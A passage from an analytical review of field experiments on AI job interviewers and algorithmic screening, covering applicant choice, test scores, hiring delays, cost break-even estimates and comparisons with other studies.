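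Between 80% and 85% of remote applicants chose the AI in every week of the 14 but the last. Among walk-in applicants, the share who chose it rose from about half in the first week to between 72% and 78% in weeks seven to thirteen. Jabarian and Henkel describe the choices as relatively stable over the 14 weeks, which is true of the remote applicants but not the walk-ins. They don't examine the rise among walk-ins, but recruiters may have learned to present the AI more favourably, or sites may have had longer queues.

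Convenience probably explains much of the AI's popularity. Benzell and Fradkin attribute it to flexible scheduling and immediate availability, and Jabarian also named availability as a key reason on the podcast. Someone who has applied to several call centres may prefer an interview now to a slightly nicer one tomorrow. Chicago Booth's article suggests that applicants may also have chosen the AI because they saw it as fairer or more objective, or because its interviews were more standardised. The survey found no difference between the AI and human groups in how fair applicants thought their interviews were, although people in the choice group may have expected one.

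Applicants' choices were also somewhat related to their attitudes to AI. Of all survey respondents, 47% expected AI at work to help them personally more than it hurt them, 34% expected equal help and harm, and 19% expected more harm. In the choice group, the AI interviewer was chosen by 77% of those who expected more help, 72% of those who expected a balance, and 65% of those who expected more harm. The choice group figures come from only 186 people, and the link is statistically significant only with controls. Most of those who expected more harm still chose the AI, which fits the idea that they were choosing a quick interview.

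Women chose the AI more often than men (80% to 76%), and Jabarian said on the podcast that the difference was statistically significant. He connected it to the survey result and suggested that minorities may find human interviews threatening. Women were also more likely than men to be remote applicants, who chose the AI more often, but this explains only about half a percentage point of the difference. Women who look after children may also have more use for an interviewer who can call in the evening.

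PSG could separate convenience from preference by offering one group both interviewers at the same time and by the same means, such as a phone call at 3 p.m. tomorrow. A second group could choose between an AI interview now and a recruiter tomorrow. The difference between the two groups' choices would show how much of the AI's popularity came from speed.

### Test scores and the choice of interviewer

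Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the tests that followed the interview. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 on the language test, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a recruiter, and 47.5 out of 100 on the analytical test, compared with 49.8. Jabarian and Henkel call this "negative AI sorting", meaning that weaker applicants were more likely to choose the AI.

Both gaps shrink by about a quarter, to 0.17 and 1.7 points, but remain statistically significant after adding the controls the researchers used for job offers, including the job and site. But only about a quarter of the applicants who chose an interviewer have scores, and the interviewer may have affected who reached the tests.

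To deal with this, the researchers also compared people who had the same kind of interviewer. They compared applicants who chose the AI with those whom PSG had assigned to it, and did the same for human recruiters. Adding the difference between the two assigned groups recovers the full gap in scores:

| Part of the gap | Language test (out of 6) | Analytical test (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI, compared with assigned to it | −0.04 | −1.18 |
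| Assigned to the AI, compared with assigned to a recruiter | −0.09 | −0.45 |
| Assigned to a recruiter, compared with chose one | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Chose the AI, compared with chose a recruiter | −0.23 | −2.23 |

The difference in the second row can't be due to sorting, because those applicants had no choice of interviewer. It accounts for about two-fifths of the gap in language scores and a fifth of the gap in analytical scores. The simple comparison therefore exaggerates how much weaker the people who chose the AI were, especially in English.

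The controls also weaken the differences in the other two rows. With the controls, people who chose the AI score 0.005 points lower in language and 0.7 points lower in analysis than people assigned to it. The analysis difference is borderline significant, and the language difference is not significant. People who chose a recruiter no longer differ clearly from those assigned to one on either test.

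This doesn't rule out sorting. Most people assigned to the AI would have chosen it anyway, so they would look much like the people who chose it even if sorting were strong. Sorting should be easier to see among people who chose a recruiter, because most applicants assigned to a recruiter would have picked the AI. With controls, those who chose a recruiter had language scores only 0.04 points higher than those assigned to one (95% interval −0.04 to 0.11). Weaker applicants may have been more drawn to the AI, but the difference was small and partly reflected the kinds of jobs and sites they applied to.

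### What a choice could tell an employer

Even a small difference raises the question of whether an employer should consider which interviewer an applicant chose. Jabarian and Reshidi study this in *Choice as Signal*, the second paper to use the experiment's data. The abstract of the 2026 version of the main paper doesn't mention the choice group or the applicant survey.

In the study's model, applicants differ in several abilities, such as language and analytical skill, and the AI and human interviewers measure each ability with different precision. Applicants know their own strengths and choose the interviewer more likely to make them look good. The firm then sees the interview results and decides whether to hire each applicant.

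An applicant's choice of interviewer can be informative about their ability, as a simplified example with a single ability shows. Suppose a firm hires anyone who scores at least 50 in an interview, and it has 100 strong applicants whose true score is 60 and 100 weak ones whose true score is 40. One interviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and the other's 15. The precise interviewer would pass 98 strong applicants and 2 weak ones, while the imprecise interviewer would pass 75 strong applicants and 25 weak ones. Strong applicants should therefore choose the precise interviewer, and weak ones should choose the imprecise one.

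According to Chicago Booth's summary of the paper, who benefits depends on whether the firm uses the choice and whether applicants know that it does. Compared with a process in which the firm assigns the interviewer, the results are:

| | Firm | Stronger applicants | Weaker applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ignores the choice | Loses | Gain | Gain |
| Firm uses the choice without applicants knowing | Gains | Gain | Lose |
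| Both sides know that the choice matters | Gains slightly | Gain slightly | Lose |

If the firm in the example lets applicants choose their interviewer but ignores that choice when judging them, it hires 98 strong applicants and 25 weak ones. If it had sent everyone to the precise interviewer, it would have hired 98 strong applicants and 2 weak ones. Strong applicants gain nothing from choosing in this simple version because they would have had the precise interviewer anyway. In the full model they can gain too, since someone with excellent English and poor arithmetic can avoid the interviewer who is better at detecting poor arithmetic.

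If the firm uses applicants' choice of interviewer without their knowing, it rejects everyone who picked the imprecise interviewer, because they are all weak. It hires everyone who picked the precise one, including the two strong applicants who had an unlucky interview. It ends up with all 100 strong applicants and none of the weak ones. Real choices would be a much less reliable guide, but weaker applicants would still be hurt by an option that seemed meant to help them.

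**Both sides know.** Weak applicants now realise that picking the imprecise interviewer counts against them, so some pick the precise one instead. As more do so, the firm learns less from the choice and has to rely more on the interview, which reduces its gains. Weak applicants are still worse off than under random assignment, because they can no longer benefit from an imprecise interview without their choice counting against them.

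PSG's experiment was close to the first case for remote applicants, because recruiters couldn't see whether someone had chosen their interviewer. The model predicts that more people will get offers in this case. If people who made a choice had received offers at the same rates as people assigned to the same interviewer, about 9.5% of the choice group would have got one. The actual figure was 9.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results don't show the predicted increase, although the experiment could have missed a small one. The 9.2% also includes walk-in applicants, whose recruiters did know whether they had chosen.

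The model also assumes that applicants know which interviewer suits them, which is doubtful because most had never spoken to an AI interviewer. An applicant who chooses an interviewer to get an interview tonight reveals nothing about their ability. If convenience drives most choices, employers can learn little from them. PSG can learn even less about applicants' written English and reasoning, which its tests measure directly.

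Westover's *AI Adoption as Screening Design*, an article in the Human Capital Leadership Review, gives preliminary estimates of how precisely human and AI interviewers measured language and analytical skill. For language, the precision was 7.95 for human interviewers and 7.86 for the AI. For analytical skill, it was 7.55 for human interviewers and 9.66 for the AI. The article's references list Henkel instead of Reshidi as a co-author of the paper, so its figures warrant some caution.

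Precision normally means one divided by the variance of the errors. By that definition, the two interviewers were almost equally precise in measuring language, while the typical error in analytical skill was about 13% larger with a human. Applicants with strong analytical skills should then have favoured the AI, but those who chose it had lower analytical scores. Applicants may have misjudged which interviewer was more precise, or had another reason for their choice, such as when they could have the interview.

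Jabarian and Reshidi also simulated a process in which every applicant has both an AI and a human interview. According to *AI Adoption as Screening Design*, job offers rose by about 7% and dismissals and other employer-initiated departures fell by about 24%. Nobody in the experiment had both interviews, so these figures depend on the model being right. Two interviews should also be more accurate than one, whoever conducts them, because their errors partly cancel out. To show that combining AI and human interviews is better, the researchers would need to compare the combination with two human interviews or two AI interviews, and account for the cost of the second interview.

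The model's main practical lesson is that giving applicants the right to ask for a human interviewer, which people usually think of as a protection, could harm weaker applicants if employers can see and use the choice. Chicago Booth suggests limiting how firms use this information, or assigning interviewers arbitrarily. Hiding the choice from the decision-maker, as PSG did for remote applicants, would be a simpler way to keep the option without penalising anyone for using it. This would be harder when the recording reveals who conducted the interview and most applicants choose the same kind of interviewer.

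Jabarian, Reshidi and Henkel have a Microsoft grant to study AI in hiring further, according to Florida State University's *FSU economics professor studying AI’s impact on hiring* (2026). One of their questions is how employers compete when they rely on similar AI interviewers. If one call centre marks applicants down for choosing the AI, they can apply to another that ignores the choice, but not if every call centre marks them down for it.

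## Time and cost for the firm

Many applicants probably chose the AI because it could interview them sooner. It did, but the people it interviewed then waited longer for an offer. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel report how many days each stage took for remote applicants who went on to start a job:

| Stage | AI group, median | Human group, median | AI group, average | Human group, average |
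|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application to first interview contact | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1.93 |
| Interview contact to offer | 6.69 | 2.58 | 11.46 | 6.14 |
| Offer to first day of work | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.69 | 11.59 |
| Whole process | 22.00 | 19.00 | 24.71 | 19.67 |

Using AI shortened the typical wait for an interview from about 12 hours to 8 but lengthened the typical wait for an offer by four days. On average, the AI group waited 1.4 days less before the interview and 5.3 days more after it. The time from offer to first day of work didn't differ significantly between the groups.

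The whole process took an average of five days longer with the AI, an increase of about a quarter, though Jabarian and Henkel call it only "slightly longer". This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to ten days. There is stronger evidence that offers took longer (p = 0.004 for the averages).

PSG can lose an applicant to a rival at any point before it makes an offer, so saving a few hours before the interview doesn't make up for losing several days after it. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that every minute saved before the interview is a big win for the firm. Chicago Booth's article mentions that the AI is always available, but not that offers took longer.

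### How the queue moved

With the AI, applicants don't have to wait for a recruiter to be free to interview them, but they then wait for a recruiter to find time to review each interview.

Such a queue can last for months even if recruiters keep up with new work. For example, if 140 AI interviews are already waiting and a site receives 20 more a day, recruiters who review 20 a day will keep every new applicant waiting a week. At 25 reviews a day, they would clear the backlog in four weeks, and the wait would almost disappear.

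In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, Benzell guessed that recruiters put off reviewing AI interviews because they don't enjoy listening to them. Fradkin thought the delay arose because recruiters can score their own interviews immediately, while the system assigns AI interviews for later review. If Fradkin is right, PSG could shorten the wait by changing how it schedules reviews.

Some of the delay may come from causes other than reviewing. In the paper's main text, the second stage starts at the first attempt to interview an applicant, although in the chart's notes it starts at the interview itself. Under the main text's definition, if Anna called an applicant who was busy and reached them three days later, those three days would count as part of the wait for an offer. Applicants were more often unavailable when the AI called than when a human did. The second stage also includes the time applicants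 spent taking the tests and any wait for a suitable vacancy.

The records also leave out everyone who gave up or took another job during the hiring process. Half of the human group's remote hires heard from a recruiter within about 12 hours, but people who lost interest during a longer wait wouldn't be among the hires. These figures also exclude walk-in applicants, who received most of the offers.

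PSG doesn't seem to have lost many workers because of the slower offers, since the AI group received more offers and accepted them at about the same rate. Faster reviews might have made the gain larger. However, the delay could also have made PSG's results look better, because people with other job offers are the least likely to wait a week, and those who remained may have been more likely to turn up for work. That could partly explain why a larger share of the AI group started work after accepting an offer, even if the AI's interviews were no better.

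### When an AI interview pays for itself

Jabarian and Henkel estimate how many interviews a firm must conduct before the AI pays for itself:

n* = F ÷ (c_H − c_AI)

- **n*** is the break-even number of interviews.
- **F** is the one-time cost of setting up the AI, which they put at $10,000.
- **c_H** is the cost of a human interview. It consists of the interviewer's time multiplied by their wage, plus a fixed amount for things such as supervision, training and staff turnover.
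- **c_AI** is the cost of an AI interview.

For the Philippines, they use $2.48 for a human interview and $1.30 for an AI interview at the lowest of three price levels. Each AI interview then saves $1.18, and the firm recovers its $10,000 after

10,000 ÷ (2.48 − 1.30) = 8,475 interviews.

The researchers repeat the calculation for higher wages and higher AI prices:

| Cost of a human interview | AI at $1.30 | AI at $2.06 | AI at $3.03 |
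|---|---|---|---|
| $2.48 (low wages) | 8,475 | 23,810 | Never |
| $3.50 (middle wages) | 4,545 | 6,944 | 21,277 |
| $6.37 (high wages) | 1,972 | 2,320 | 2,994 |

The firm saves $5.07 per AI interview when wages are high and the AI is cheap, and it breaks even after fewer than 2,000 interviews. If wages are low and the AI is expensive, each AI interview costs 55 cents more than a human one, so the firm never recovers the $10,000.

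The savings are small in the Philippine case. The AI group has about 27,300 transcripts. If each came from an interview that saved $1.18, PSG would have saved about $32,000 in three months, or $22,000 after the set-up cost.

The formula also leaves out the value of the extra workers. If PSG earned a hypothetical $100 for each person who started a job, the ten extra starters per 1,000 applicants would bring in about $1,000. Cheaper interviews with the same 1,000 applicants would save about $800, since only 68% of the AI group's applications have a transcript. The effect on hiring could therefore matter more to the firm than the savings on interviews.

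### Allowing for failed interviews

In a second model, Jabarian and Henkel assume that some AI interviews crash and that a recruiter has to repeat them. If φ is the share that crash, the cost of an AI interview rises to c_AI + φ × c_H. With a 5% failure rate, Philippine wages and the lowest AI price, this is

1.30 + 0.05 × 2.48 = $1.42.

The saving falls from $1.18 to $1.06 per interview, and the break-even point rises to 9,434 interviews. At the 7% failure rate the researchers observed, the break-even point would be about 9,900. Another 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI. If recruiters interviewed those applicants too, the firm would need about 11,300 interviews to break even.

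The researchers expect the failure rate to fall over time according to

φ(t) = 0.25 × e^(−κt) × (1 + λt ÷ n₀)^(−γ)

where t is the number of months since launch. The first factor after 0.25 represents improvements in the vendor's technology, which arrive at a rate κ. The second represents what the firm learns from its own interviews. It conducts λ = 5,000 a month, γ sets how much it learns from them, and n₀ sets how soon that learning takes effect. They choose these values so that the failure rate falls from 25% at launch to 5% after a year.

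The published break-even numbers assume a 5% failure rate all year, which the researchers acknowledge in a footnote is optimistic. The 25% starting rate doesn't affect these numbers, although the researchers say it makes them conservative. If the failure rate instead fell by the same percentage every month, from 25% to 5% over the year, the firm would need about 15,000 interviews to break even, or three months' worth.

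### The cost of reviewing

The cost figures are estimates, and Jabarian and Henkel warn against reading them as PSG's accounts. They reduced the firm's estimate for a human interview by a third, which implies an original figure of about $3.70. At that figure, PSG would recover the cost of setting up the AI after about 4,200 interviews. The $10,000 set-up cost is also an assumption and covers only a payment to the vendor. If staff time preparing the system doubled that cost, the break-even number would double too.

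A more serious problem is that the formula omits the time recruiters spend reviewing AI interviews. Recruiters also review their own interviews, so the relevant figure is the extra time it takes to review a conversation they weren't part of. The 2025 paper doesn't report how long either kind of review takes.

The $1.18 saving per interview would disappear if recruiters spent roughly four and a half extra minutes reviewing each AI interview. The median AI interview lasted 9.6 minutes, and Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that human interviews were about the same length. At $2.48 per interview, including overheads, a recruiter's time therefore costs about 26 cents a minute. The transcript of a 9.6-minute interview runs to roughly 1,400 words and would take about six minutes to read in full, while playing the whole recording would take nearly ten.

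Even three extra minutes of review would raise the cost of an AI interview from $1.30 to about $2.06, the middle price in the table, and the break-even number to around 24,000. Recruiters who skim the transcript might need less time, and the extra minutes would cost less if some overheads don't grow with review time.

Higher wages increase the AI's savings less than the table suggests, because they also make reviewing more expensive. In the high-wage case with the cheapest AI, the saving covers between seven and eight extra minutes of reviewing per interview, which is more than in the Philippines but not enough to play the whole recording. Whether the AI saves money therefore depends on how much extra time reviewers spend on each interview, which the researchers didn't include.

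### What voice agents cost now

The name of PSG's vendor is confidential, so the researchers used a comparable company's list price of $0.08 a minute. ElevenLabs' product page *Conversational AI* listed the same rate in July 2025, when the price included the language model. At this rate, a 9.6-minute interview costs 77 cents. The researchers raised this to $1.30 to allow for higher prices during the experiment and other expenses such as compliance.

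ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents pricing* still listed a rate of $0.08 a minute in late November 2026. But the company's *How much does ElevenAgents cost?* now lists the language model as a separate charge, although the paragraph on voice-only calls doesn't mention it. If the charge applies to interviews like Anna's, they cost more than they did in 2025, and a firm would need more of them to break even. The $1.30 estimate may still be high enough, because it leaves room for about 5.5 cents a minute on top of the list price.

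A large customer could also pay less than the list price. At 5,000 interviews a month, a firm would need about 48,000 minutes, nearly four times what the largest standard plan includes. ElevenLabs offers "significant discounts at scale" to customers with custom contracts. Assuming no extra charges, a price of 6 cents a minute instead of 8 would save another 19 cents per interview, less than the cost of one minute of a recruiter's time. Even if the software were free, the firm wouldn't save enough to cover the cost of playing every recording in full.

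### The analysis in later versions

A later version of the paper still includes the analysis of time and cost. Benzell and Fradkin, who discussed that version, mentioned the slower offers and an estimate of the AI's economic value. They skipped over the estimate. Benzell called it "pretty speculative" but thought it plausible that the AI saves a lot of money.

Jabarian and Henkel mention neither time nor cost in the abstract of the 2026 version. The omission suggests that they don't consider the time and cost analysis a main finding, but it doesn't mean that they have dropped it, since the 2025 abstract had no figures for time or cost either. The advantage they now stress, consistent interviewing, doesn't depend on the AI being cheaper or faster.

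## Other field experiments on AI in job interviews

PSG's applicants were all seeking entry-level telephone work in one country, but two other research teams have run randomised experiments in real hiring for technology jobs. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI interview as an extra step before recruiters chose whom to meet. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested interviews that applicants recorded alone. Neither experiment compared an AI interviewer with a human one, so neither tests the 12% gain in offers that Jabarian and Henkel found.

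### An AI interview before human review

The AI interviewer in *Better Together* comes from micro1, a recruitment company where two of the four researchers hold positions. It interviews applicants by video for 30 to 40 minutes, including a short coding task for technical jobs. A language model chooses the questions and adapts them to the applicant's answers. The system then rates each skill the job needs as "not familiar", "junior", "mid-level" or "senior", and gives the recruiter a report, the recording and the transcript. PSG's voice agent, Anna, interviewed applicants but did not judge them.

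The 2026 version of the paper covers two experiments. In the first, 4,323 people applied for four junior roles: front-end developer, software tester, data engineer and machine-learning engineer. Of these, 1,108 completed the AI interview, and the researchers randomly split them into two groups. Recruiters saw the AI's report on one group but only the usual application materials for the other.

In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior front-end developer job. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 of them to a process that began with the AI interview. The other 8,957 went through ordinary screening, in which recruiters chose people from their CVs with the help of a scoring algorithm. In both experiments, the applicants whom recruiters chose had a final interview with a human, and the main outcome was whether they passed it.

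| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 1,108 who had completed the AI interview | 34,493 applicants |
| What differed | Whether recruiters saw the AI's report | The whole process before the final interview |
| Finalists | 140 | 70 |
| Passed, with AI | 46% | 54% |
| Passed, without AI | 29% | 34% |
| Difference in points | 17.5 | 20 |
| 95% interval | 1 to 34 | −3 to 43 |

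The first experiment tests whether the report helps recruiters choose among people who have already done the AI interview. The second tests whether requiring the interview gives a firm better finalists. The results could differ because about three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview in the second experiment never completed it.

If the best developers refused to spend 40 minutes talking to software, the first experiment would still show that the report was useful, because it never includes those developers. The second would show weaker finalists. But if only the keenest applicants sat through the interview, the second experiment could show a gain even if recruiters ignored every report.

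In the second experiment, finalists from the AI process had also practised by answering technical questions for half an hour or more, while those from the CV process had not. In the first experiment, everyone had the same practice. The second experiment also counts finalists who didn't turn up as failures, and someone who has already spent 40 minutes on the firm's hiring process may be more likely to turn up.

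There were too few finalists to tell whether dropping out and practice made much difference. The two estimates differ by only 2.5 points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −26 to 31. Aka and colleagues also say that they can't reliably compare the two estimates.

Of the 35 finalists from each process in the second experiment, 19 passed in the AI group and 12 in the CV group, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The evidence from the first experiment is a little stronger, but its groups were uneven. Among software testers, the average CV score was 84 out of 100 for people whose reports recruiters saw and 75 for the others. Among data engineers, the averages were 79 and 69. Random assignment rarely produces gaps this large. However, the AI rated the skills of the groups with higher CV scores about the same as those of the other groups or lower, so they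 may not have been stronger candidates.

Recruiters in the AI process also had a larger group of applicants to choose from. The researchers estimated by simulation that this alone could explain at most 4.5 points of the 20-point difference in pass rates. Even that limit is probably too high, because only about 6,400 people completed the AI interview, fewer than the 8,957 in the CV group.

One strength of the second experiment is that the final interviewers didn't know which process a candidate had come through, whereas PSG's recruiters knew which interviews Anna had conducted. The main weaknesses are the small number of finalists and the outcome measured. Passing another interview doesn't show that someone can do the job, and the researchers have no data on productivity or retention. The control group also had no first interview, so a half-hour call with a human recruiter might have improved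 the choice of finalists just as much.

The trade-off in time differs from PSG's for the same reason. PSG's applicants would have had an interview anyway, so the AI interview didn't take more of their time. At micro1, applicants spent a total of about 4,170 hours on the AI interview. The researchers estimate the AI interview would cut recruiters' work from 160 hours to 82, so each recruiter hour saved took about 53 hours of applicants' time. This estimate assumes the higher pass rate is real.

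The 2025 version of the paper also compares 575 AI interviews with 575 human interviews for similar jobs. Human raters and the language model Claude scored the transcripts. The AI interviews scored 0.5 standard deviations higher for the quality of technical questions and 2 standard deviations higher for conversational flow, and their scores varied less. The smaller variation fits Jabarian and Henkel's claim that AI interviews are more consistent, and it comes from a different system. But applicants were not randomly assigned to AI or human interviews, so the two groups may also have differed.

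### The 5.9-point difference in new jobs

The 2025 version of *Better Together* also reports that applicants from the AI process were 5.9 percentage points more likely to find a new job. Five months after the experiment began, the researchers checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles for jobs started during that time. About 23.5% of people who had passed the AI interview listed one, compared with 17.6% of people in the CV group who had the highest CV score. The standard error of the difference is 2.9 points in the main text and 2.6 in the abstract.

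The 5.9-point difference doesn't show that an AI interview helps people find work. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to the AI or CV process, but the difference is between two groups selected afterwards by different rules. The AI's pass mark was also much stricter. About 1% of those assigned to the AI process passed (286 people), while about one in six of the CV group shared the top CV score (1,400 people).

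The comparison can test whether the AI picks people whom other employers also want, but much of the difference may come from who was willing to do the interview. According to the 2026 version, 21.1% of people who completed the AI interview and failed it reported a new job, compared with 16.0% of those who never completed it. The people the AI rejected also did better than the CV group's top scorers, by 3.5 points. More than half of the 5.9-point difference could therefore reflect how hard people were looking for work rather than the AI's judgement of their skills.

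### Recorded interviews with no interviewer

Avery and colleagues studied what happens before anyone judges an interview. From April 2024, they advertised real jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and content creators on behalf of an organisation, and 3,296 people applied. All applicants received an e-mail saying that they had passed the first stage, with instructions for the next step that the researchers varied at random.

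| Next step | Applicants | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Book and attend a live Zoom interview with a person | 94 | 68% |
| Record answers alone | 2,535 | 40% |

The recorded interview had five questions, including one about a time the applicant felt overwhelmed. Applicants had a minute to practise each answer and up to two minutes to record it. The Zoom interviewer read out the same five questions and had instructions not to depart from them.

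The share of applicants who continued fell by 45 points, or 53%, when they had to record an interview instead of clicking a link. The main weakness of this comparison is that clicking a link takes seconds, so some people will click to keep their options open but won't spend a quarter of an hour on an interview, whoever conducts it. The Zoom group is a fairer comparison. The completion rate was 28 points lower for the recorded interview than for the live one. The 95% interval for that gap is wide, from about 18 to 38 points, because the Zoom group had only 94 people.

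Losing half the applicants did not improve the pool, because stronger applicants dropped out about as often as the rest. Among people whose CVs scored in the top quarter, 89% clicked the link and 40% completed the recording, almost the same rates as for everyone. People with postgraduate degrees and those with the most experience also dropped out at similar rates. Men and women were equally likely to click the link, but women were 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recording.

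To find out why people dropped out, the researchers showed job advertisements to 606 people with suitable skills who said they would apply. Each then saw an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those invited to a recorded interview thought the firm had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% among those invited to a live one. They also rated the process as less fair (6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8), but didn't expect it to take more effort. Recordings cost a firm little, so applicants can infer less about their chances from an invitation to make one. The participants were only saying what they would do in a hypothetical situation, but their answers followed the same pattern as real applicants' behaviour.

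The researchers also told about half of the people invited to record an interview that an AI would assess it, and told the rest that the hiring team would. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower in the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Requiring video instead of audio alone lowered completion by 6 points. Applicants seem to have objected much more to recording answers without an interviewer than to being assessed by an AI.

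Other evidence suggests that AI assessment can also deter applicants. Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, found that fewer people applied when a language model would judge them, with a larger fall among women. But this was an online experiment with no real job on offer. Participants also decided whether to apply under human, AI and mixed assessment, which made the difference between them easy to notice.

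### Recruiters and an AI tool scoring the same answers

Anna never scored applicants, so the PSG experiment can't show whether an AI would judge them well. Avery and colleagues tested this on 1,019 completed interviews. Four professional evaluators scored the recordings, with at least one per applicant. A commercial AI tool scored the same interviews from the transcripts alone, using the same criteria, such as communication and adaptability.

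The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.43. For comparison, the correlation among the four evaluators was 0.66 on a sample of 100 applicants whom they all scored. Ranking people by the AI's scores or the humans' scores would therefore produce different shortlists. These are the shares among the top quarter:

| | All scored applicants | Humans' top quarter | AI's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
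| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% |

The second row covers mostly Black and Hispanic applicants. The table doesn't show which shortlist is fairer, because nobody measured how good these people were at the job. Part of the difference may also arise because the evaluators heard voices and often saw faces, while the AI tool had only text.

The researchers then looked up applicants on LinkedIn about a year after they had applied, and 44% of those they found had a new job or role. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of this, compared with 3.9 points for a human score. When the researchers used both scores together, the figure for the AI score fell slightly to 6.8 points, while the figure for the human score fell to 0.9. The difference between 6.8 and 0.9 is only borderline significant.

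The AI tool learned from more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so its scores resemble a panel's view more than one person's. Comparing it with the average of several evaluators might be fairer. But given how closely the four agreed, averaging their scores would strengthen the link with new jobs by only about 16%, from 3.9 to 4.5 points, so disagreement between evaluators doesn't explain most of the AI's lead.

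Habits the evaluators shared could explain more of it. Their scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. The evaluators seem to have formed an impression early and kept to it. Their scores also rose during the day and predicted new jobs less well. This gives some support to Jabarian's view that fatigue makes recruiters inconsistent, although these four evaluators were judging recordings rather than conducting interviews.

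The AI's scores explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the humans' scores explained 0.6%, so neither predicted much. Finding a new job within a year is also a rough measure of an applicant's quality, because it depends on luck, location and how hard someone looks. The result favours the AI tool over these four evaluators, but it doesn't show that the AI could pick the best employees.

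### Why applicants seem to accept AI in one study and avoid it in another

In the PSG experiment, 78% of applicants who made a choice picked the AI, and 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to it. In the other two studies, most people never completed the automated interview. These results are not directly comparable, because the PSG figures measure choice and refusal, while the other studies' figures measure completion.

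| | PSG's voice agent | micro1's AI interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Call-centre work, Philippines | Junior developer | Technology jobs, United States |
| Interviewer | AI, live | AI, live | None |
| Length | 10–20 minutes | 30–40 minutes | Up to 15 minutes |
| Comparison group | Interview with a recruiter | CV screening | Clicking a link, or a live interview |
| Reported loss | 5% refused the AI | 75% did not complete | 60% did not complete |
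| Share of | Interviews with a transcript | Everyone invited | Everyone invited |

The last two rows explain much of the apparent contradiction. PSG's 5% excludes applicants who never answered the call, while the other two studies count anyone who ignored an invitation as a lost applicant.

By a similar count, about 29% of applicants assigned to PSG's AI have a transcript of a comprehensive interview. Some transcripts are missing, so the share who completed such an interview could be considerably higher. Even so, the 5% figure is not evidence that Filipino applicants were far more willing than American ones to complete an automated interview.

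The 78% measures something different because applicants in PSG's choice group could ask for a recruiter if they disliked the AI, while people invited to record their answers had to do so or drop out.

Many more applicants dropped out when asked to record an interview than when asked to interview over Zoom. PSG, however, made more offers to the AI group than to the human group, which would have been hard if the AI had driven away a large share of applicants. Convenience can't fully explain the difference, because applicants could make a recording whenever they liked and still avoided it.

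Conversation may be part of the explanation. Anna responded to applicants and took their questions, which a recording can't do. But micro1's AI also held a conversation, and three-quarters of the people invited didn't complete the interview, so conversation alone isn't enough to get most people to complete one. That interview was two or three times as long as PSG's, included a coding task, and followed an application that took only a few minutes. The micro1 experiment had no group invited to an equally long interview with a person, so it can't show how many people left because of the AI.

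The type of job probably matters too. Call-centre work requires talking to strangers on the telephone, whereas a programmer may reasonably see a recorded speech as irrelevant to the job. To separate these explanations, an employer would need to randomly assign applicants from the same pool to a live AI, a recording or a human, keep the questions and length the same, and include everyone it invited in the results.

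### No replication so far

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the PSG experiment by early December 2026, either with another employer or in higher-skilled jobs. The economics database IDEAS lists three papers that cite the 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper, but judging by their titles, none is about hiring. Jabarian and Reshidi's paper on choice uses the same 70,000 applicants. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026), a randomised trial registered in August, tests AI skills training and AI-assisted assessment of CVs, but not AI interviewers.

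*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, which covers research up to early September 2026, calls the PSG study "unusually direct outcome evidence". It also warns against pooling studies of AI in recruitment into a single average effect, because they differ in their tasks, applicants and outcomes. For example, it would not be meaningful to average the results of the experiments here, which include a 12% rise in job offers, a 20-point rise in passes at a final interview and a 45-point fall in the share of applicants who continue.

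The closest evidence for higher-skilled jobs comes from micro1's past records of 4,372 candidates for 183 roles. Aka and colleagues tested how well a statistical model could predict who would pass the final human interview, with and without the AI interview's results. They measured the chance that the model ranks a random person who passed above a random person who failed, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Adding the AI interview's results raised this chance from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles and from 0.78 to 0.86 for all other roles.

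The smaller gain makes sense if an experienced person's CV already contains much of what recruiters would learn from an interview. The researchers therefore expect AI interviews to help less with senior jobs than they did in the two experiments. But the records include only people recruiters had put forward after an AI interview, so they can't show how senior applicants would react to being asked to take one.

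## Records of employers that let algorithms screen applicants

Chicago Booth suggested that machine screening could evolve into AI selection, but PSG did not try this, and its recruiters made every hiring decision. Many employers, however, already use algorithms to decide which applicants a recruiter will look at. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities studied the records of one vendor, Pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

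### What the algorithm assessed

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that Pymetrics designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning. The algorithm did not use their CVs, names or race.

For each job, Pymetrics had at least 50 of the client's current employees play its games, then trained a model to distinguish them from random people in its database. Applicants scored well if they played like the employees the client had picked, whether or not those habits helped anyone do the job.

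Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of a position's applicants scored below 0.5. PSG's algorithm, by contrast, removed about one applicant in twenty before the interview.

Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, because the average position had 2,404 applications, too many for people to review by hand. They didn't have the employers' final decisions, so employers may have advanced some applicants marked "do not recommend."

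### The test for adverse impact

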